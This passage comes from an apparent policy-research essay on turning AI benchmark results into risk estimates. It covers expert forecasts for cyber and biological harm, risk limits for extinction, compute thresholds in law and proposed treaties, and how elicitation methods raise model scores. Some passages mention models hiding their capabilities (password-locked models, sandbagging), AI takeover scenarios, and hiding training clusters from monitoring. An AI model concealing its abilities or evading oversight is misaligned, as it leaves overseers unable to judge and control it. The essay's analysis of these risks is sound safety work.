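Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of a cyberattack. ("Expert elicitation" means getting estimates from people, not eliciting a model's abilities.) In their scenario, a criminal gang breaks into a large company, and the step was to create malicious software and get it running. Professional forecasters had estimated that the gang would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

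The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the gang's chance with that model's help. Each expert wrote down a figure alone, discussed it with the others, and revised it. They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. If the other steps stayed the same, the whole attack would be 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

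Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues had to drop the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The more interesting problem is that the experts worked in two groups whose views diverged, though both had the same information about the model. One group thought that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help gangs with modest skills. The other thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks, and its estimates barely moved from 25%. Murray and colleagues suggest that the largest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter, in which case more puzzles wouldn't help.

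Later work covers more of the chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models in which experts estimate tens of quantities, each at five levels of ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links benchmark scores to expected yearly losses from cyberattacks.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same chain as above, with harm per success in place of q. It measures the harm from cyberattacks in dollars. Its evidence of ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute's practice network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts in a later evaluation. The paper estimates that giving the public access to a model this capable would add about $68 billion a year to a worldwide cost of roughly $500 billion. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, restrictions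 would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public model.

These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves, and their range for the worldwide cost runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out any help that AI gives defenders. They didn't derive their proposed threshold from the calculation. They would require stronger safeguards once a model, given a fixed budget, completes the practice network at a rate clearly above zero, and they say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed. So even in cyber, where the data are best, the calculation shows why a threshold is needed but doesn't determine where to set it.

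Anterola and colleagues gave no numbers for biology, not even illustrative values for the number of attempts or the casualties. Researchers can check estimates about cyberattacks against thousands of real ones, but sophisticated biological attacks in modern times are so rare that there is nothing to check estimates against.

### What forecasters say about epidemics

Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly, without going through the steps. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The participants then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical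 capabilities, assuming models had reached them by early 2026.

The median expert's starting figure was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory experiments. In another scenario, where AI let half of non-experts make a living virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against misuse, and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders.

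This is probably the closest anyone has come to tying a named test result to the probability of a large catastrophe. Most respondents expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey.

Estimates made after April 2025 did not rise to about 1.5%, as the conditional forecasts had implied they would. Later that year the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters and specialists in connection with Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups of respondents differed, which may explain part of this. But it also looks as though people found the test result less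 alarming once it had happened, or had never strongly connected it to the danger.

The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median respondent had expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the trial's three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists had the least accurate median guess, at 40%. After learning the result, the respondents who took part again lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which novices with models succeeded five times as often as those without, the median rose to 0.7%. Forecasters therefore treat such trials as relevant, though a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled their original estimate.

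There are other reasons to be careful with these numbers. The follow-up counts laboratory accidents as human-caused outbreaks, but accidents are not attempts, and a model might affect them quite differently. A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the effect of the capability itself. A forecaster told to assume that models passed a hard test by early 2026 might also assume that AI was progressing faster in general, and raise the estimate for that reason.

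### The missing last factor

None of this work estimates the risk of extinction. The cyber estimates cover only financial losses, and the epidemic estimates cover epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, while the world's population is 82,000 times that. Estimating extinction risk from the epidemic figures would also require q, here the share of such epidemics that would end in extinction.

Take the institute's figures at face value for a moment. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, and it stands in for the first two factors of the chain, n × p. To keep the added risk of extinction under one in a million, q would have to be no more than

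0.000001 / 0.012 ≈ 0.00008

or about one in 12,000. A model that matched the virologists would break the invented limit if extinction followed more often than that, and would meet it if extinction followed less often. No study tells us which. History can't supply the answer, since nobody would be around to record the event, and the forecasters have no track record on it for the same reason. RAND's inconclusive finding on pathogens is compatible with figures on both sides of one in 12,000.

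*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, in which both superforecasters and experts rated biological threats as less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. These forecasts are for the world as a whole and don't show how the danger changes when a model passes a given test.

### How much risk, and who decides

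Risk limits from other industries could be applied to extinction, but they differ widely in the extinction risk they would allow. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators let an industry expose each individual to a one in a million chance of death a year. An extinction risk of one in a million a year exposes everyone on Earth to that same chance, so it seems acceptable by this standard.

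Regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable limits in different industries and countries run from one in a million a year down to one in 100 billion. One in a million for extinction would put the death of everyone at the lenient end of what regulators accept for the death of a thousand. The Dutch nuclear rule becomes a hundred times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths:

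limit = 10⁻⁵ / N², for 10 × N deaths a year

For 8.2 billion deaths, the rule sets a limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year. No test or calculation could show that a model met this limit, and the rule was not written with extinction in mind.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes extinction bad, which testing can't settle. An extinction risk of one in a million per year amounts to an average of 8,200 deaths a year. A technology that cured a few common diseases could easily save more lives than that, so someone who counts only lives lost and saved might accept an even higher risk. But people who care about the generations that would never exist will think this count leaves out most of the loss.

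The usual ways of choosing a limit don't help much either. Regulators sometimes look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, but drivers choose to drive, and most of the people a model might kill will have had no say in its release. Regulators can also weigh costs against benefits. The maritime industry, for example, borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out scientific advances, and it would also be odd to allow a company a greater risk of causing extinction because its revenue is higher.

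Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit, because companies keep much of the benefit while other people bear the risk. Experts seem less willing to leave it to governments. In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts about thresholds (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below them. They didn't agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. The questions were about thresholds in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about thresholds for extinction risk.

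It is harder to settle who has the authority to accept a risk when the risk is extinction, because a regulator in Washington or Brussels would be accepting it on behalf of billions of people who can't vote for the government that appointed the regulator. That is a good reason to want an international limit, but not to wait for one, because until then companies accept some level of risk with every release and aren't obliged to say what it is.

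### Tiny probabilities of an unlimited loss

There is a more basic objection to reasoning from extinction to a threshold. If P is the probability of extinction and V is how bad it would be, the expected loss is

P × V

If V has no upper limit, any P above zero outweighs every ordinary benefit. Suppose someone puts V at 10³⁰ future lives and claims that a harmless-looking translation program has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of ending humanity. The expected loss is 10¹⁵ lives, over 100,000 times the number of people alive. Nobody has any evidence for 10⁻¹⁵ rather than 10⁻²⁰, yet the decision would rest on this unsupported figure. Somebody else could claim, with as little evidence, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance that withholding the program would end humanity. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging.

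A limit on probability partly answers Pascal's mugging. With a limit of one in a million, a claimed risk of 10⁻¹⁵ is far too small to matter, however large V is. V still influences which limit people choose, but they choose it once, in public, and can argue about it. Another reply is to cap V, for instance by counting only people now alive. This also avoids the problem, but anyone who thinks future generations matter will find it unacceptable.

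A third reply is to require some support for every factor in the chain, such as real attackers, test results, and a physical route to extinction. The translation program would fail this requirement immediately. But the requirement can become a demand for proof, which nobody will have for an unprecedented event until it is too late. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety when a harm is severe and irreversible, which seems right once a risk has passed some basic test of plausibility.

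A milder version of the problem remains after all of these replies. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that q is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average is about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the view the analyst thinks is probably wrong. With ten attempts a year and a limit of one in a million, the allowed chance of success is one in 10,000, whereas the analyst's favoured view alone would have allowed one in 10. A 10% doubt is ordinary and it would be reckless to ignore it, so this is not a mugging. But the threshold now depends on whether that doubt should be 10% or 1%. More tests of the model won't settle that, but research on who would survive a catastrophe, and whether they could recover, might.

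## Training compute as a marker of dangerous scale

Governments that want to act before there is a model to test mostly rely on training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance from the hardware:

C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s the top speed of each in operations per second, u the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and t the length of the training run. With 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips doing low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, a run reaches 10^26 FLOP in about four months.

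Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give several reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. It is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Because it rises with cost, a limit based on it spares small firms. Most importantly, it tracks ability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as training compute rises, and models with fewer such errors tend to be more capable. However, Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

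*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that around the time scaling laws became well known, researchers also reported "emergent" abilities, which large models had, smaller ones lacked, and nobody could easily predict. If abilities appear suddenly at a certain size, it makes sense to look for that size and stay below it. Officials could also count chips and control their export, which they could not do with ideas. Gupta and Reddie think this convenience led governments to regulate compute as a proxy for harm while neglecting the harm itself.

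### The limits in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. They didn't need permission to train. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold as of July 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same general threshold.

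The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

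Officials did not present either limit as the point at which a model could cause extinction. The American order mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, and the European law compares models with one another. Both limits seem to reflect how much compute the largest models had used when officials wrote the rules. In 2024 the American limit was higher than the training compute of any known model, and the European limit was about equal to that of the largest.

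The European limit quickly became outdated. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A higher limit would spare regulators from examining many ordinary models. But if the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, there is also a case for lowering the limit.

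### Caps meant to prevent extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a treaty aimed at preventing human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". To keep anyone from building one, the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers could not give an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

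Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small private cluster could reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned range would be impractical.

The MIRI team chose the 10^24 FLOP threshold based on existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, was close to the best available in August 2025. The team expected models below 10^24 FLOP to be safe with the methods of that time, and wanted some margin in case methods improved. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. They concede that "nobody knows" what scale is particularly dangerous.

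Although the treaty's definition is about extinction, its compute cap is closer to the highest scale at which the team felt confident than to an estimate of where extinction-level danger begins. By mid-2025, there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and none had caused extinction. Choosing a cap this way is defensible if setting it too high could be fatal and setting it too low only means losing useful technology. However, the cap doesn't help determine whether a particular model at 10^26 FLOP is dangerous.

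In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives another reason for a low cap. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause the harm directly, if it can help build a successor that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. The cap has to stop even the least capable of these models, and it has to do so before training finishes, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

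Other proposals range from 10^21 to 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, lists figures of 10^21 from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes technical means of stopping runs above a critical threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares treaty proposals, puts that threshold at 10^25. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of a 10^27 cap, with registration of runs above 10^25.

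| Limit | FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| American order of 2023 (rescinded) | 10^26 | Reporting to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk, with duties to test, report and secure |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 | Ban, with monitoring from 10^22 |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | Ban |
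| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Ban, with registration from 10^25 |

Training compute thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a million. Some of that range reflects different purposes, since a threshold that triggers paperwork can be lower than one that triggers a ban. But the thresholds for bans alone differ by a factor of a thousand, and Andrea Miotti helped write both the proposal at 10^21 and a later one at 10^27. The thresholds would probably be closer together if researchers had good evidence about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

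### Guesses at a dangerous generation

Some estimates tie the danger to a generation of models instead of a number of training operations. In late 2025, when GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were current, one forum writer argued that the next generation had at least a 0.4% chance of setting humanity on a path to extinction. The writer extrapolated the trend in capabilities and concluded that the next models would probably be safe, but listed four ways this could be wrong: scaling laws might fail and let abilities jump, current models might be hiding what they could do, taking over the world might require less ability than people think, or there might be some other mistake. The writer gave each of these at least a 0.1% chance and added them to get 0.4%.

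The sum is easy to follow, but the 0.1% figures reflect how confident the writer was willing to be, not anything measured about the models. Another person could put 1% or 0.01% on each line with about as much support. The arrival of GPT-6 and the Claude 5 models in 2026 hasn't shown which estimate is right, because someone who had put the risk at 0.4% and someone who had put it at 0.004% would both have expected humanity to survive.

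In 2024, Heim and Koessler also focused on the next generation, "models above the frontier", which they placed at 10^26 to 10^27 operations. They thought these models were the most important to cover because they might have dangerous abilities nobody had seen before. The same argument applies each time the frontier moves, so it supports looking hardest at the newest models but doesn't show which generation will be dangerous.

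### Hooker's case against fixed limits

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed limits are shortsighted and likely to fail. No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so officials can't tell whether they have set the limit correctly. The rules also leave it unclear which operations count, so developers could choose a way of counting that keeps them under the limit. A limit on training compute also doesn't account for the abilities a model gains when people use more compute to run it.

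Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters (weights), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B did the same to BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods had made up for their smaller size.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the problem for compute limits, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore took only about five times as much compute, despite having more than 22 times as many parameters. Llama-3 8B was still the better model.

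Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute limits. They see compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and they want capability tests to determine which safeguards a developer needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it assesses the risk in full. A developer whose model exceeds the compute limit but turns out to be harmless should be able to drop the precautions. Heim and Koessler regard new training methods as gradual progress that regulators can keep up with by updating the limit, rather than as a way around the rule.

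The reply works well for harmless models above the limit, whose developers lose only some time and money on tests, but less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody is obliged to examine. A regulator can learn from a few misses and move the limit when the harms are ordinary, but a single miss that leads to extinction could leave no chance to correct it. The limit therefore has to be set far below any scale that people suspect is dangerous, which means it will catch more harmless models.

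Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The index is a good idea, but a percentile is a poor marker of extinction-level danger. A rule that examined the top 5% of each year's models would examine the same share whether none of that year's models were dangerous or half of them were.

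### Small models in 2026

The trend that Hooker described has continued. In the RAND paper *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, fraud and voice-cloning campaigns, and found that ordinary consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all of them.

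Puri argues that lowering the compute limits would not solve this, because everyday work such as transcribing calls or predicting protein shapes takes more compute than the harmful campaigns do. Stricter limits would therefore block hospitals and call centres before they blocked fraudsters.

Puri's evidence consists of model sizes and benchmark scores, and he acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models for the benchmarks. The best model on that leaderboard scored only 52%. Fraud and disinformation are also far less severe than extinction. The results show that small models soon gain abilities that once required a large one, but this matters for extinction only if the same happens with much more dangerous abilities.

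General compute limits were also never likely to catch specialised systems, because a model trained for one purpose can be very good at it with little compute. This is presumably why the American order had a lower limit for biological data. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, on modest hardware.

### How a fixed limit drifts

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs C₀ operations of training today, and that better methods divide the requirement by g every year. After t years it needs

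C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

A capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and about 4.6 × 10^24 if it improves sixfold. Only the second figure is below the EU's limit.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | Years until the need falls to 10^25 | Years until it falls to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
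| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

All of these rates are within the published range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which a later one matched an earlier one with less compute, and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. However, there were few pairs, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

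One difficulty is that algorithmic progress may have no single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold over the decade, or 1.35-fold a year. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25.

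This probably slows the drift over time. Reproducing a 10^27 capability with 10^24 FLOP requires methods that work well at 10^24, where the gains may be smaller. The table assumes a constant rate, so it could be too pessimistic in its later years. But progress also comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain measured at 2023 scale, in logarithmic terms, to the switch from an earlier network design to the transformer. Another change like that could use up a treaty's safety margin all at once.

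These rates describe text prediction and general benchmarks, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities might fall faster or more slowly. The rates also leave out any gains from elicitation.

MIRI's draft treaty would try to stop models from becoming more capable for the same compute by banning research into better training methods. For training runs in the monitored range, inspectors would allow only techniques from an approved list and would watch for signs of such gains. Barnett thinks a restriction like this would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. Research is much harder to police than data centres, and if it continued in secret, the compute cap would have to keep falling.

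A cap becomes harder to enforce as it falls, because smaller clusters are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how visible data centres of different sizes would be, mostly from their cooling equipment. The table below combines their findings with the compute each cluster could deliver in about four months at half its top speed.

| H100 chips | FLOP in about four months | How easy the site is to find |
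|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^27 | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | Satellites can usually find it if nobody has disguised it |
| 1,000 | 10^25 | Has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 10^24 | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |

If a capability needed 10^27 FLOP today and efficiency improved threefold a year, the necessary cluster would shrink from the top row to the second in about two years and to the container in about six. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would shrink to the container in less than four. Faster chips would shorten these times further. The 10,000-chip limit for satellites comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

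### The compute behind closed models

Outsiders don't know how much compute went into training most of the leading models of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post from December, quotes Anthropic as stating that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases "considerably less". According to the post, the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who has written a lot about the scale of these models, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but not necessarily the largest. He thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more. Outside estimates for Mythos 5 go above 10^27 FLOP, but they are based on the memory of the chips that run such models, not on anything Anthropic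 has disclosed. The training compute of the largest models, which matter most here, is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

Nesov also guesses that Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 to 4.8 with less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, Opus 4.6 took less than ten times the compute of GPT-4, which researchers estimate at above 10^25 FLOP. Yet by METR's estimates, Opus 4.6 can complete tasks about 180 times as long as GPT-4 can. Compute is a bad guide to which of two models is more capable when they are three years apart, though it may still be a fair one for models from the same year.

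backslashN worries that treaties based on monitoring large clusters may already be too late. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, then a cluster of about 10,000 H100s could train one in four months, and that is roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The danger is less immediate than this makes it sound, because a secret project would also need Anthropic's methods and data, and without them the same compute would produce a weaker model. But methods spread as researchers publish their work and change jobs, and no limit on compute prevents that.

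## What full elicitation means and how each method works

Elicitation can keep raising a model's scores for years after its developers finish training it. The methods work for different reasons. Almost anyone can use some of them, but others require a laboratory.

One invented task can illustrate all the elicitation methods. A school wants a weekly timetable for 40 teachers and 30 rooms, and two lessons clash if they need the same teacher or room at the same time. Writing a timetable without clashes is hard, but a short program can count the clashes in a finished one.

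### Methods that leave the weights alone

A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a vague request for a timetable may get a page of general advice. If the request lists the rules and includes last year's timetable, far fewer answers fit, and a larger share of them are good. Details that should be irrelevant can also affect the quality of the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Worked examples often help more than explanations because they show both the format and the standard expected. The examples don't always have to be in the prompt. *ELICIT* (2024) describes a method that, in four small models, often matched or beat prompts with 16 worked examples while using no more text than the question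 alone.

Step-by-step reasoning lets the model do more computation before it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of work for each token it produces, so a one-word answer gets very little. If it has to answer 47 × 86 immediately, it must produce 4,042 without any working. If it first writes 40 × 86 = 3,440 and 7 × 86 = 602, it can read those results back and only has to add them. For the timetable, it might start by listing the part-time teachers, who are the hardest to place.

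Tools let a model use programs for tasks it does badly itself. A model that is poor at writing timetables may be good at writing software that produces them, but this only helps if it can run the software. A scaffold also returns the results, so the model can find and fix clashes in the timetable without starting again. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools but pass it with tools released later.

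The gain from repeated attempts depends on how well someone can pick the best one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the overall chance of success is the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, multiplied by v, the chance of picking out a good attempt when there is one. Suppose the model writes a timetable without clashes in 2% of attempts. A program that counts clashes makes v equal to 1, so 100 attempts give an 87% chance of success. Picking one of the 100 timetables at random would still succeed only 2% of the time. A vote among the answers can replace a checker when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Repeated attempts therefore suit mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, much better than bridge design, where the final check requires building the bridge.

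In longer reasoning, the model continues a single attempt instead of starting over each time, as it does with repeated attempts. If giving the sports hall to the youngest pupils on Monday leads to a dead end, it can go back and avoid similar choices. How much longer reasoning helps depends heavily on earlier training. Asking older models to keep thinking helped only up to a point, and the large gains came after developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The main choice left to the user of such a model is how much reasoning to pay for.

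Several agents can share the work, with one drafting the timetable and another looking for clashes. Each then has a shorter job, and a fresh copy may catch a mistake that the original keeps missing. Copies of one model share many weaknesses, though, so a mixture of models may do better. The Frontier Model Forum describes pairing a model that is good at ideas but bad at implementation with one that has the opposite strengths. Testing either model alone would miss what the two could do together.

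### Methods that change the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. They minimise

L(θ) = − average of log p(y | x; θ)

where x is a question, y is the example answer, θ stands for the weights, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stress that this formula is the same wherever the examples come from. People might have written them, or a stronger model, or the same model on its best days. If none of the examples contains the behaviour the developers want, fine-tuning has no means of finding it.

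Training a model on human examples can also make it perform worse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training the agents to work like the humans might have lowered their results.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers but no examples of good ones. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually limit how far the model can drift from where it started, so they maximise

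average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the original model, q is the trained one, KL measures how different their answers are, and β sets the strength of the limit. As Li and Liu show, the ideal solution is

q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

where R is the reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and a timetable earns 1 if it has no clashes and 0 otherwise. Training then multiplies the odds of a good timetable by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that succeeded 1% of the time will succeed more than 99% of the time. A model that succeeded once in a billion attempts will still succeed only once in about 45,000.

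Even that is optimistic in the second case, because the model would need about a billion attempts to produce one success that training could reward. Reinforcement learning can make a rare success routine, but it has trouble teaching a model to do something it almost never does. Partial rewards, such as a point for every clash removed, help because training can then reinforce small improvements before the model fully succeeds.

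### Three meanings of "fully elicited"

Fully elicited performance could mean the best conceivable result, the best result from known methods on a fixed budget, or the best result that a particular kind of user could get. If S(m, e) is the score of model m with elicitation e, these are

- best conceivable: the maximum of S(m, e) over every possible e
- fixed budget: the maximum over known methods that cost no more than B
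- named user: the maximum over whatever that user could find, afford and carry out

Nobody can test the best conceivable result because there are too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, and any untested one could work better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the framework as accounting for this by treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

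The best conceivable result would be useless as a measure of capability even if somebody could find it. Some possible prompts contain the complete answer, so almost any model that can copy text would get full marks.

A fixed budget is testable because it specifies an amount of work. A developer can allow six engineers, four weeks, $200,000 of computing and every method published by June, then report the best score they reach. A second team can try to beat it on the same terms. Neither team will find the exact maximum, but if several good teams get similar scores, it is less likely that a far better one is possible on that budget. Teams also learn from how a model fails. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to distinguish three causes of failure: bad prompts and broken tools, which are easy to fix; limits that an attacker might overcome only in some situations; and real gaps in ability.

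When the user is specified, testers compare that user with their own red team, a group that plays the part of attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. They couldn't match everyone who works on open-source AI, but they can read the same published methods as a lone terrorist. The comparison becomes outdated as people find new methods, often soon after a release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers either allow a margin for new methods or put an expiry date on their results.

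What users can do depends a great deal on their access to the model:

| Kind of user | Methods within reach |
|---|---|
| Member of the public with a chat window | Instructions, examples, longer reasoning and a few repeated attempts |
| Programmer who pays for access | Also tools, scaffolds, many attempts and several agents, plus fine-tuning if the developer sells it |
| Small group with the weights and rented chips | Also supervised fine-tuning of its own choosing |
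| Well-funded laboratory with the weights | Also large-scale reinforcement learning |

A fixed budget usually covers more than a named user could do, but not always. For example, a chemical company might be able to fine-tune a model on thousands of its own laboratory records that no outside tester has.

This scheme doesn't fit models that act by themselves well, because they have no user. Redwood Research therefore separates two uses of elicitation: setting an upper bound on what people could get out of a model, and setting an upper bound on what the model might do if something in deployment triggered behaviour that testing had not. For the second use, the budget should match what the model would have in deployment, including its tools, permissions and running time.

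### When the ability lies somewhere else

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such answers. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability. Their example is translating single words from French into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

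Many prompts fall between these, such as one that includes a few grammar rules and the 50 words people most often get wrong. A rough check is to give the same prompt to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does nearly as well, most of the ability came from the prompt.

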